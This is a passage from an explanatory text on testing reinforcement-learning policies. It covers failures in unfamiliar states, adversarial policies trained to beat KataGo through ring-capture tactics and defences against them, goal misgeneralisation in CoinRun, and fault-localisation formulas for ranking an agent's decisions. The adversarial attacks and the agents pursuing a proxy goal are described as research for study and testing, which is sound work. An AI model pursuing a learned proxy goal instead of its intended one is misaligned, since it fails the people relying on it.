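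A replay buffer also keeps old experience, but it stores what the agent did at the time. Self-trajectory augmentation returns the current policy to the old state and has it act again. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models trained by reinforcement learning, where a state is a prompt with a partly written answer. In one experiment, an earlier version of a model wrote the first half of each answer and the final version finished it. With at least eight attempts per problem, this method solved more of the hard problems than having the final version write everything. With fewer attempts, neither method was consistently better. The final model could make good use of partial answers that it rarely produced any more, so starting from an unfamiliar state sometimes helped.

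Random starts also helped in Amidar. Witty and colleagues trained one agent that took 50 random actions at the beginning of every training game. It earned almost double the ordinary agent's reward from human starts and in all the edited versions of the game, and it did better in every other condition. Agents whose training stopped before their scores levelled off also did slightly better in unfamiliar states than the fully trained one.

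Practice in reachable states can also help in unreachable ones, though the reason is less obvious. Weltevrede and colleagues explain it with a cross-shaped gridworld. The agent starts at the end of one of four arms and has to reach the centre, and each starting point has its own background colour. Along the best routes, each colour always goes with the same direction, so the agent can succeed by learning colours and ignoring its position. An agent trained in the usual way failed when the background had a new colour. Their method, Explore-Go, has the agent wander for a random number of steps before each training episode. The agent then sees every colour in every part of the cross, so it cannot rely on colour to choose a direction. An agent trained this way succeeded even with colours it had never seen.

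An unfamiliar state is a problem only if the policy responds to what is unfamiliar about it. Mustakim and Lehnert describe an agent that searches an endless grid for a goal and observes only whether its last move took it closer or further away. Because the agent doesn't observe its position, a rule based on its recent moves and observations works as well a thousand steps from the goal as it does three steps away. They use the example to show how a policy that treats many situations as the same can succeed in places it has never been.

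### Later variations on these tests

More recent tests vary this design. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs a policy 100 times before its final stage of training, in a gridworld of connected rooms, and records which rooms it enters. It then places the finished policy at 10 random positions in each of those rooms and counts how often it completes its task on the first attempt. A tester could similarly use mutant executions to find starting points for a second round of tests.

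*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for starting states that make agents fail. Agents playing a two-player cooperative game scored lower when they started from these states. Agents trained with a varied set of partners were more robust than agents trained only with themselves. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of states the first group encountered in training, an explanation consistent with the Amidar and Humanoid results.

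Some policies act on a memory of earlier observations as well as the present one, and update that memory at every step. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) tested such agents by altering a single frame in an otherwise normal run. The altered frame could be disastrous for the policy, and its influence could stay in the agent's memory and distort decisions long afterwards. When an agent of this kind leaves its route and comes back, its memory may therefore still be in an unfamiliar state. A tester who groups states only by what is on the screen will treat visits before and after the detour as the same, even though the agent may act quite differently.

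### Losing competence: strong Go programs

Humanoid agents fall over and the Amidar agent stands still, though both are skilled in the states they usually visit. The board game Go is a good test of whether stronger agents also fail this way, because the best Go programs are far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could also query KataGo's network for its response to any position. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games with KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting the researchers consider much stronger than the best human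 players. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect. For most of the game, KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence. This confidence often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. More search helps KataGo a little, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take more than an hour per move.

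KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it trained mostly on positions that arise between two equally strong players, who would not normally steer towards these rings. Mutant executions would be unlikely to find them either. Changing some of KataGo's own moves would lead to new positions, but reaching a ring also requires the opponent to play a long series of otherwise bad moves. An attacker trained for the purpose can find such a series, but scattered random changes almost never will.

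An attacker looks for the worst states it can find, so KataGo could blunder in only a small proportion of unfamiliar positions even though the attack wins 97 per cent of games. Relay evaluation doesn't select states for their difficulty, so its figure of 81.6 per cent is an average over the states that other agents happened to visit. This makes it the better guide to what will happen after an ordinary disturbance. An attack shows that the policy can do at least this badly when something steers it towards its weak points.

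### Defences in Go

An earlier version of the attack had caused KataGo to end the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against the protected program, the new attacker found the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After further training against such networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

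Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people thought this was why it misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers did.

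| Defence | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not exactly comparable because the amount of search differs. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, gives 27 per cent for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The defences make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096.

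Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended network beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker could still beat it with a ring of a slightly different shape. To a human player, these variations are minor and no harder to deal with. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring that won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

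*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two types of network and reports that this substantially reduced the success rate of the original style of attack from 70.44 per cent. The Go results give some reason for caution, since a program's resistance to an existing attacker has been a poor guide to how it does against one trained specifically to beat it.

If a policy passes tests in every state on a list of unfamiliar states, that is good evidence about how it behaves in those states and very similar ones. But the states have to be similar in how the policy processes them, which people are bad at judging. Neither skill in familiar states nor the policy's confidence is enough to show how it will behave in a different kind of state, so a tester has to try it there.

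### Keeping competence and pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can also stay skilful in an unfamiliar state but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dealt with the obstacles well but often went past the coin to the end of the level.

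Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so nothing there favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. In the tests, they counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased.

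*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses why ordinary training allows this. Training usually aims to maximise the average reward over all levels. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and is away from the end in 1 level out of 1,000. A policy that always runs to the end misses the coin only in those levels, so it averages 0.999 points. Training that gets within 1 per cent of the best possible average could easily produce this policy.

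The alternative is to judge a policy by the level where its regret is largest. Regret is the best reward any policy could earn on a level minus the reward this policy earns there. Running to the end has a regret of 1 in the rare levels, however rare they are, so training that comes close to minimising the maximum regret would not produce this policy. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret.

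In practice the method only approximates this ideal. In the paper's gridworld experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels showed goal misgeneralisation. Agents trained with existing methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust, although these methods did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They are also limited to the levels that the generator can produce, so if it can only put the coin at the end, they have no high-regret level to find.

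### Telling the two failures apart

In a competence failure, we can predict that the policy will probably do badly, but not exactly what it will do. For example, a Humanoid agent that takes over in a strange posture might fall in any direction. In a goal failure, we can often predict the behaviour in some detail if we have correctly guessed which goal the policy is pursuing. If a CoinRun agent heads for the right-hand end, we can predict where it will go in a level we have never seen, and that it will probably avoid the enemies on the way.

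A single failure is often consistent with both explanations. On the bottom square of the board's fifth column, the straight-line policy goes right and misses the goal two rows above. It may have no useful rule for squares outside the middle row, or it may have a good rule for getting to the right-hand edge. To tell which, we would have to see what it does from many other squares, or put an obstacle in its way and see whether it goes round. Even then, saying the policy has a "goal" summarizes what it does across many states. The paper on minimax regret carefully describes policies as behaving "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal".

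The pass condition also has to check whether the agent achieved the intended goal. If a CoinRun test only requires the agent to reach the end of the level alive, agents that ignored the coin will pass. A cruder test is often enough to detect a loss of competence, since a robot that has fallen over will fail almost any sensible condition.

Mutant executions can expose a goal failure only if different actions by the agent can lead to a state where the intended goal and the learned one require different behavior. For example, one wrong turn would take Suau's coffee-fetching robot into the printer room, where it would make an unwanted photocopy. The test would detect this failure as long as the pass condition required coffee. In CoinRun, the agent's actions cannot move the coin from the end of the level, so an agent that has only learned to go right will look as if it has learned to get the coin,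 however many of its actions a tester replaces.

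## How passing and failing runs are turned into a ranking

For each mutant execution, the tester knows which states the agent met, whether it took the default action or the policy's own action in each state, and whether the run passed. Pouget and colleagues use this record to rank the states with spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), a technique software engineers use to find the line of a program that causes a bug.

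### Finding a faulty line in a program

An engineer runs the program on a set of tests and records which lines each test executes. *SFLKit* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2022) treats a line that executes mainly in failing tests as a suspect.

Suppose a theatre sets its ticket prices with a three-line program. Line 1 sets the price to 10. Line 2 runs only for front-row seats and changes the price to 20. Line 3 runs only for pensioners and subtracts 3. Line 3 is wrong because the discount should be 30 per cent, but the mistake affects only pensioners in the front row, who pay 17 instead of 14. The program has ten tests: four adults in ordinary seats, two adults in the front row, one pensioner in an ordinary seat and three pensioners in the front row. The three tests with front-row pensioners fail.

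SBFL needs four counts for each line. The letters stand for executed or not executed, and passed or failed.

| | Test failed | Test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test executed the line | $a_{ef}$ | $a_{ep}$ |
| Test did not execute the line | $a_{nf}$ | $a_{np}$ |

For line 3, $a_{ef}=3$, $a_{ep}=1$, $a_{nf}=0$ and $a_{np}=6$. A formula then turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) mentions more than a hundred such formulas, and Pouget and colleagues use four of the best known.

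$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

Ochiai multiplies the share of failing tests that executed the line by the share of tests that failed among those that executed it, then takes the square root. A line therefore scores high only if both shares are large. The formula comes from a 1957 study of where flatfish live around Japan.

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

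Tarantula scores each line of code by comparing the share of failing tests that execute it with the share of passing tests that do. A line scores 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if only failing tests execute it.

$$\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}$$

The last term in Zoltar's denominator is much larger than the others unless $a_{nf}$ or $a_{ep}$ is zero, so any line that some failing tests skip and some passing tests execute gets a score close to zero. If a program has only one faulty line, every failing test must execute it, so its $a_{nf}$ is zero and so is the last term.

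$$\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep}$$

Wong-II ignores tests that did not execute the line. It is also the only one of the four measures whose score keeps growing as the engineer adds more tests of the same kind.

| Formula | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Tarantula | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Zoltar | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Wong-II | −4 | 1 | 2 |

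All four formulas rank the faulty line first. Line 2 is correct but comes close behind, because every failing test also involved a front-row seat. If the tests had included two pensioners in ordinary seats and only one adult in the front row, line 2 would have ranked first. The ranking gives the engineer an order for inspecting the lines, but that order depends on the tests. Pouget and colleagues note that no formula is best for every program, and recommend using several.

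### From lines to states

To rank a policy's decisions, Pouget and colleagues treat each abstract state as a line of code and each mutant execution as a test. A test either executes a line or doesn't, but in a mutant execution the agent can take the default action in a state, follow the policy there, or never reach it. Pouget and colleagues count only the executions in which the agent visited the state.

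Each of these runs counts once, however often the agent returns to a state, because the choice between default and policy is fixed for the whole run. Pouget and colleagues add a similar rule for the random default in the conference version of their paper. The agent draws one random action for each mutant state and repeats it on each return, so each run tests a single alternative in that state.

Leaving out the runs that never reached the state makes the comparison fair. The random draw takes place after the agent arrives, so it cannot affect whether the agent gets there or what happens on the way. Among the runs that reached the state, those with the default action and those with the policy's action therefore differ beforehand only by chance, like the two groups in a randomised trial. The theatre example lacked this protection because the choice of test customers determined which lines executed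 together, which is why line 2 looked faulty.

Comparing passing and failing runs is fair only if every run has the same mutation rate. Sun and colleagues used SBFL to find which pixels of a photograph matter to an image classifier. They masked random pixels, then masked fewer the next time if the classifier's answer had changed and more if it had not. This keeps passes and failures in balance, but adjusting the mutation rate in the same way would make the scores misleading. Runs at a high rate fail more often and also contain more default actions, so the default action will seem to cause failures even where it is harmless.

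Suppose 1,000 runs at a rate of 0.1 fail 20 per cent of the time, 1,000 runs at a rate of 0.5 fail 80 per cent of the time, and every run visits a state where the choice of action makes no difference. Over all 2,000 runs, 70 per cent of those that take the default action in that state fail, compared with 41 per cent of those that take the policy's action. This false difference comes from combining runs made at different rates. It would not affect a state that appears only in the high-rate runs, so combining the runs also changes the order of the states. It is safer to choose a rate first and count only the runs made at that rate.

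### The direction of the score

The four formulas give high scores to states whose execution is associated with failure, so the ranking depends on what "executed" means. Pouget and colleagues count a state as executed when the agent keeps the policy's own action there. Taken literally, this makes $a_{ef}$ the number of failing runs in which the agent followed the policy in that state, and the highest-ranked states are those where following the policy is associated with failure.

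If $a_{ef}$ counts the failing runs in which the agent kept the policy's action, the Ochiai score measures the reverse of importance. Suppose that, for some state, every run passes if the agent keeps the policy's action and fails if it takes the default. No decision could matter more, but $a_{ef}$ is zero, so the Ochiai score is also zero.

The earlier work on images uses the same definition. Sun and colleagues count a pixel as executed when it is visible and a test as failing when the network's answer changes, which they call "slightly abusing" the notions of passing and failing. They then uncover the highest-ranked pixels first until the network recognises the picture. This makes sense only if high scores mark the pixels that help recognition, but the literal counts would give those pixels low scores. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) repeats the definition for policies,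 with a random action as the default.

Pouget and colleagues' results suggest that their experiments ranked the most important states highest. High scores fall on states where a wrong move would have serious consequences, and policies that keep only the top-ranked decisions often perform well. Neither result would be likely if the program had followed the written definition.

One way to correct it is to let "executed" mean that the agent took the default action. The other is to keep the definition and swap passes with failures, so that the formulas give high scores to states where following the policy goes together with success. The calculations below use the first correction, so $a_{ef}$ and $a_{ep}$ count the failing and passing runs in which the agent took the default action, and $a_{nf}$ and $a_{np}$ count those in which it followed the policy.

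### Two states compared

Suppose that 900 runs visit one state and 40 runs visit another.

| | Common state | Rare state |
|---|---|---|
| Default action, run failed ($a_{ef}$) | 72 | 8 |
| Default action, run passed ($a_{ep}$) | 108 | 0 |
| Policy's action, run failed ($a_{nf}$) | 288 | 12 |
| Policy's action, run passed ($a_{np}$) | 432 | 20 |

In the common state, 40 per cent of runs fail whichever action the agent takes. In the rare state, all the runs with the default action fail, compared with 37.5 per cent of those with the policy's action. The Ochiai scores are

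$$\frac{72}{\sqrt{360 \times 180}} \approx 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{\sqrt{20 \times 8}} \approx 0.63$$

The next table gives all the scores, and also the scores under the literal definition.

| Formula | Common state | Rare state | Common state, literal definition | Rare state, literal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Tarantula | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
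| Zoltar | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 |
| Wong-II | −36 | 8 | −144 | −8 |

With the corrected definition, all four formulas rank the rare state first. Ranking by number of visits, which Pouget and colleagues use for comparison, puts the common state first, with 900 visits against 40. With the literal definition, every formula except Wong-II ranks the common state first, and Wong-II ranks the rare state first only because that state has smaller counts.

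The choice of correction also affects Wong-II's ranking. If we swap passes with failures instead, the common state scores 432 − 288 = 144 and the rare state scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the common state comes first. The other three formulas still rank the rare state first.

Tarantula is the only measure that gives the same score, 0.5, to every decision that makes no difference. Ochiai gives the common state 0.28 even though both actions did equally well there, so an Ochiai score means little until we compare it with others from the same set of runs.

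Of the four formulas, Zoltar's score changes most abruptly. If one of the eight runs with the default action in the rare state had passed, the state's Zoltar score would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.0004, while its Ochiai score would have dropped from 0.63 to 0.57. The reasoning behind Zoltar also fits programs better than policies. A single faulty line can cause every test failure in a program, but a mutant execution can fail because of a default action in any of many states. For almost any state, the agent will have followed the policy there in some failing runs, so the Zoltar score depends mostly on whether any run passed with the default action there.

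Runs that never reached a state have to be left out of its counts, because including them can change the ranking. Suppose this example had 1,000 runs in total, of which 400 failed, and we counted a run that never reached a state as one in which the agent didn't take the default action there. The rare state's Ochiai score would fall to 0.14, because 380 of the failures happened in runs that never reached it. The common state's score would fall only to 0.27, so the order of the two states would be reversed.

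If the agent visits a state but never takes the default action there, Ochiai and Tarantula divide zero by zero. At a mutation rate of 0.2, this happens to about a third of the states that appear in exactly five runs. Wong-II gives such a state a score of 0, which would place it above the common state in the example. The same would happen to states that no run visited, but Pouget and colleagues use a separate rule to give them the lowest score.

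### Decisions that are worse than the default

A low score can also mean that the default action did better than the policy. Suppose 40 runs visit another state. All 8 runs that took the default action there passed, while 24 of the 32 that took the policy's action failed. The choice of action strongly affects the outcome, but $a_{ef}$ is zero, so the state gets a Tarantula score of 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, below states where the choice makes no difference.

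A high rank therefore means that the policy's action was much better than the default, not just that the choice of action mattered. This is a drawback for unfamiliar states, where policies often act badly. A tester looking for bad decisions should examine states with Tarantula scores well below 0.5. The literal definition would put those states first (this one would have an Ochiai score of 0.87), which is closer to SBFL's original purpose of finding faults.

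### How the pass condition and the default change the question

The ranking is based on whether runs fail more often when the agent takes the default action in a state than when it follows the policy there. The tester chooses the default action and defines failure, and either choice can completely change the order.

In the self-driving car example, where a run fails if the car crashes and the default action is to drive straight on, a sharp bend would rank high because a car that goes straight on would leave the road. A motorway exit would rank low because a car that misses it keeps driving safely. If the car had to arrive within half an hour to pass, the exit could become one of the most important states. If the default action were braking, the bend might rank lower because the car would stop before reaching it. A stretch of motorway with a lorry close behind might rank higher.

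The wording of the condition can also reverse the ranking. Pouget and colleagues define a run as a pass if the condition is true, and they phrase the car's condition as "was there a crash?", so a crash literally counts as a pass. The literal definition of "executed" reverses the ranking too, so the two reversals cancel out and the order is correct. Anyone applying the method should check both definitions, and could start with a state whose importance is obvious.

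A yes-or-no condition also discards information. In CartPole, a run counts as the same failure whether the pole falls on the tenth step or the 199th. Pouget and colleagues say the condition could be relaxed but leave this for later work.

### What the scores look like

Pouget and colleagues used two heatmaps for CartPole, one showing how often each pole angle occurs and the other showing its importance score. They found that scores are high when the pole is close to falling, although it is usually upright.

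We would expect this when the default is to repeat the previous action. If the agent repeats a push while the pole is nearly upright, the pole tilts a little and the policy has time to correct it. Near the limit, one more push in the wrong direction can end the run, and any fall counts as a failure. But the heatmap covers only the angle, so it doesn't distinguish a falling pole from one swinging back at the same angle.

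Another heatmap shows Tarantula scores for a MiniGrid maze. Each square can have up to four scores, one for each direction the agent can face. States where the agent has to turn generally score higher than those where it walks straight ahead. This is partly because the default action repeats the previous one, which is what the policy would do anyway in the middle of a straight stretch, so the two groups of runs can differ only by chance there. A random default action might turn the agent round, which could make these states look more important.

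People can already guess which decisions matter in both environments, so the heatmaps are a useful check that the ranking is not reversed. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar states where nobody knows which decisions matter.

Pouget and colleagues say that a strong claim about whether ranked lists help people understand a policy would need a user study, which they did not carry out. They cite research on programmers instead. Some of it found that programmers don't work through such lists in order, but a later large study found that even mediocre SBFL tools helped substantially.

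### The cost

The runs take time proportional to their number, and scoring adds little. It needs only four counts per abstract state, and sorting $n$ states takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations. For MiniGrid, the whole process took Pouget and colleagues a little under 29 minutes on a server with one graphics processor.

A tester who stores each run's reward and its list of states and choices can try another formula or reward threshold without running the policy again. Changing the default action or the mutation rate requires new runs. So does changing the abstraction, because the agent makes its random draw once for each abstract state. If the tester later merged two states, a run might contain the default action in one and the policy's action in the other, so it would belong to neither of the groups being compared.

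## Testing the rankings by removing low-ranked decisions

An Atari game has far too many states and combinations of actions for us to work out exactly how much each decision matters and compare the answer with the ranking, as we could on a small board. Pouget and colleagues therefore test their rankings indirectly. They build a pruned policy, which follows the trained policy in the highest-ranked states and takes the default action in all others, and measure how much reward it earns. If the ranking is good, the agent should still do well with only a few of the trained policy's decisions.

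Let $r$ be the fraction of ranked states in which the agent keeps the policy's action. In the notation used for mutant executions, the pruned policy is

$$\pi^r(h_i) = \begin{cases} \pi(s_i) & \text{if } \phi(s_i) \text{ is in the top fraction } r \text{ of the ranking} \\ d(h_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test begins with default actions in every state and restores the policy's decisions in order of rank. At each stage, Pouget and colleagues ran the pruned policy without retraining it, 100 times in MiniGrid and CartPole and 50 times in each Atari game.

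### Counting states and counting steps

Two measures describe how much of the original policy is left. The share of states restored is the number of abstract states in which the agent keeps the policy's action, divided by the number of abstract states that appeared in the ranking runs. The share of steps is the fraction of steps in a test run in which the agent follows the policy.

The share of states restored can be very different from the share of steps on which the agent follows its policy. Suppose the agent encountered 100 abstract states in the ranking runs, and 10 of them account for 80 per cent of the steps in a typical run. If only those 10 are restored, the agent still follows its policy on 80 per cent of the steps. A random tenth of the states would cover about 10 per cent of the steps on average.

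Ranking by number of visits restores the most visited states first, so it looks good when we count restored states. Pouget and colleagues found that it did much worse than SBFL when they counted the steps that used the original policy, because its pruned policies used that policy as often as possible.

Counting steps has the opposite bias. McNamee and Chockler point out that a ranking may favour states that are important but rare. The agent then takes the default action in most steps even after the tester has restored the policy's original actions in many states, so the pruned policy looks simpler when measured by steps than by states.

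### What the 2021 experiments found

Pouget and colleagues asked how much of each policy they had to restore before the agent earned 90 per cent of its original reward. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a gap in a wall and reach a goal, the trained policy averaged 0.88, so the target was about 0.79. In CartPole, the target was 180 out of 200.

Even random play scores points in most Atari games, so there they measured performance on a scale from random play to the trained policy:

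$$100 \times \frac{\text{pruned score} - \text{random score}}{\text{original score} - \text{random score}}$$

In Breakout, for example, random play averaged 1.4 points and the trained policy 19.6, which puts the 90 per cent mark at 17.8.

The table compares the SBFL ranking with a random ranking in eight of the environments. Lower numbers are better.

| Environment | States restored, SBFL | States restored, random | Steps using the policy, SBFL | Steps using the policy, random |
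|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| River Raid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The SBFL ranking needed fewer states than the random one in every environment where it reached 90 per cent. This is good evidence that the scores contain some information about which decisions matter.

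The figures for steps are less impressive. Seventeen of the 23 Atari games reached 90 per cent, but in 13 of those the agent still followed its policy in at least 84 per cent of steps. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy dropped four-fifths of the states but took the default action in only 2 per cent of steps, so it was nearly the original policy. Most of the dropped states must have been ones the agent hardly ever met. In Phoenix, the agent needed the policy in fewer steps with the random ranking than with SBFL.

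Pouget and colleagues say that pruned policies often perform about as well as the originals while taking the default action in 90 per cent of states. Only in Breakout did a policy pruned this heavily keep 90 per cent of the original reward. Pruned policies recovered half the original reward while keeping the original actions in 6 per cent of states in CartPole, and in 10 per cent in Pong and Berzerk.

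They repeated the experiment in 17 of the Atari games with a random default action. SBFL still needed fewer states than the random ranking wherever it reached 90 per cent of the reward, but the choice of default mattered more than they suggest. They report a difference of at most 10 per cent in most games and conclude that the default did not affect their findings. The difference was within 10 percentage points in 13 of the 16 comparable games for half the reward, but in only 6 of 13 for 90 per cent of the reward. Four others needed 19 to 27 percentage points more of their states, and Berzerk, Qbert and River Raid no longer reached the target. In CartPole, the share of steps rose from 22 to 61 per cent.

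### Games that never recovered

In six Atari games, the agent never regained 90 per cent of the trained policy's performance with the original default: Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. In Alien and Boxing, it did not regain half. This can happen because the tester can restore only the states in the ranking. The agent still takes the default action in any state that never appeared in the ranking runs, even when the share of states restored is 100 per cent.

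Boxing was an extreme case. With the policy restored in every ranked state, 75 per cent of the states the agent visited had never appeared in the ranking runs, so it mostly took default actions. It scored about 29 points instead of 98, only 30 per cent of the original performance. The order of the ranking could not have caused this loss, because the agent was using the policy in every ranked state regardless of order.

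The errors probably compounded, since a default action in one unranked state could lead the agent to another.

Pouget and colleagues suggest three remedies, each with a drawback.

- Run the ranking procedure for longer, so that more states get a score. They say themselves that this does not scale well to large environments.
- Use a coarser abstraction, so that more of the states in the test belong to groups that already have a score. The groups may then contain states that need different actions.
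- Let the agent follow its policy, instead of the default, in states without a rank. This guarantees full recovery once every ranked state is restored, but in a game like Boxing it could leave the ranking with little to do. If the agent spends most of its time in unranked states, it can do well however the others are ordered.

A low pass threshold may have caused problems in some of the other games, because the ranking can then miss decisions that matter only later. In Road Runner, a ranking run passed if the agent scored at least 600 points, but the trained policy averaged 30,020, so recovering 90 per cent of its score required about 27,000 points. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge this risk in general but say that the pass condition worked well in most cases.

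### A better abstraction for Breakout

Pouget and colleagues tried the second remedy in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They replaced the usual small grey image with an abstraction that keeps only the positions of the ball and the paddle, rounded to the nearest 10 pixels.

| Breakout abstraction | States restored for 90% of reward | Steps using the policy |
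|---|---|---|
| Small grey image | 10% | 54% |
| Ball and paddle positions | 40% | 41% |

The special abstraction reduced the share of steps by 13 percentage points but needed a larger share of states. The agent did not necessarily keep more decisions, because the shares of states are percentages of different totals. A game has many more distinct screens than rounded pairs of positions, so 40 per cent of the pairs could easily be fewer states than 10 per cent of the screens.

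The new groups also leave out the ball's direction. A ball moving up and a ball coming down at the same place count as the same state, although the paddle may need to move in only one of the two cases. An abstraction that included direction might do better still, but there would be more states to score.

### Why the published curves look smooth

Restoring more decisions does not always increase the reward. In a maze, for instance, a restored decision might send the agent down a new corridor, where it gets stuck because it still takes the default action at the next corner. Without that decision, it would have reached the goal by another route.

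The published graphs do not show such drops, because each point gives the best result for that share of states or any smaller share. If a pruned policy earns 70 per cent of the original reward with 30 per cent of its states and 60 per cent with 35 per cent, the graph shows 70 per cent at both points. This is reasonable for someone looking for a simple policy that works, since they would choose the better one anyway. But it hides sudden drops, which are evidence about how the ranked decisions depend on each other.

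Pouget and colleagues also made four SBFL rankings, one with each of their formulas, and used the best result at each point. This favours SBFL over the single random ranking even if the formulas are equally good, because each result depends partly on luck. If the four measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would be about 5 points too high on average. An effect of this size could not explain the gap between 21 and 79 per cent of states in Pong, but it could decide a close comparison.

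The best results for states and for steps are chosen separately, so the 21 per cent of states and 42 per cent of steps in Pong may come from different formulas or different stages of pruning. We can't assume that one pruned policy achieved both.

Even a perfectly fair curve would measure the combined effect of a set of decisions, not the effect of each one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) raises this issue for policies that can vary how much internal computation they do before each action. In its tests, cutting the computation short in selected states can change an action, and the agent may then visit different states for the rest of the run, so the measured loss also includes what happens in those states. To isolate one decision, the paper proposes starting from saved states and letting the same policy continue after each alternative. A pruned policy cannot provide this comparison because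 its default actions also affect where the agent goes next and whether it recovers.

### Ranking by causal effect

McNamee and Chockler replaced the SBFL formulas with an estimate of how much a decision changes the expected reward. For action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, they define

$$C(s_t, a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\big]$$

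The first term is the expected reward when the agent takes $a_t$ at step $t$ and follows its policy at every other step. The second is the average reward when a random action replaces $a_t$. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) call the difference an average treatment effect, as in a drug trial. This measure uses the reward directly, so the tester does not have to choose a pass condition.

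We can calculate $C$ for the board if we ignore discounting. The straight-line policy earns 1. If a random action replaces one of its moves, the agent still goes right one time in three and wins. The other two actions take it off the middle row, and this policy never comes back. So $C = 1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ for each of the six decisions. For a policy that returns to the middle row after a mistake, $C$ is 0 for the first five decisions and 2/3 for the last, because it leaves no time to recover. The importance of a decision therefore depends on how well the policy acts afterwards.

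The definition changes only one action, but McNamee and Chockler say they follow a procedure similar to SBFL, with this estimate in place of the formulas. If they used the same mutant executions, other states in the run also had default actions, and the estimate would not exactly match the quantity in the definition. On the board, the policy that returns to the middle row can correct a mistake on the fifth move only with its sixth move. If the sixth move might also be random, the fifth decision matters more than its $C$ of 0 suggests.

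They again used pruning to test the method, in 20 MiniGrid levels where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The causal ranking performed about as well as SBFL overall. They describe these results as preliminary and argue that the causal measure is more direct and easier to interpret. The levels may have been a weak test for comparing the methods, because one wrong step beside the lava ends the run, so any reasonable score should pick out the squares beside it.

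Changing one action at a time can miss decisions that matter only together. From the bottom square of the board's fifth column, the straight-line policy loses. Replacing its next move with a diagonal one does not help, because the policy then goes straight again. $C$ is therefore 0, although two diagonal moves in a row would reach the goal. McNamee and Chockler suggest that more advanced causal methods could find such combinations.

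### Ranking groups of decisions

Levin and Chockler look for these combinations by ranking clusters of states instead of single ones. Their method has five steps.

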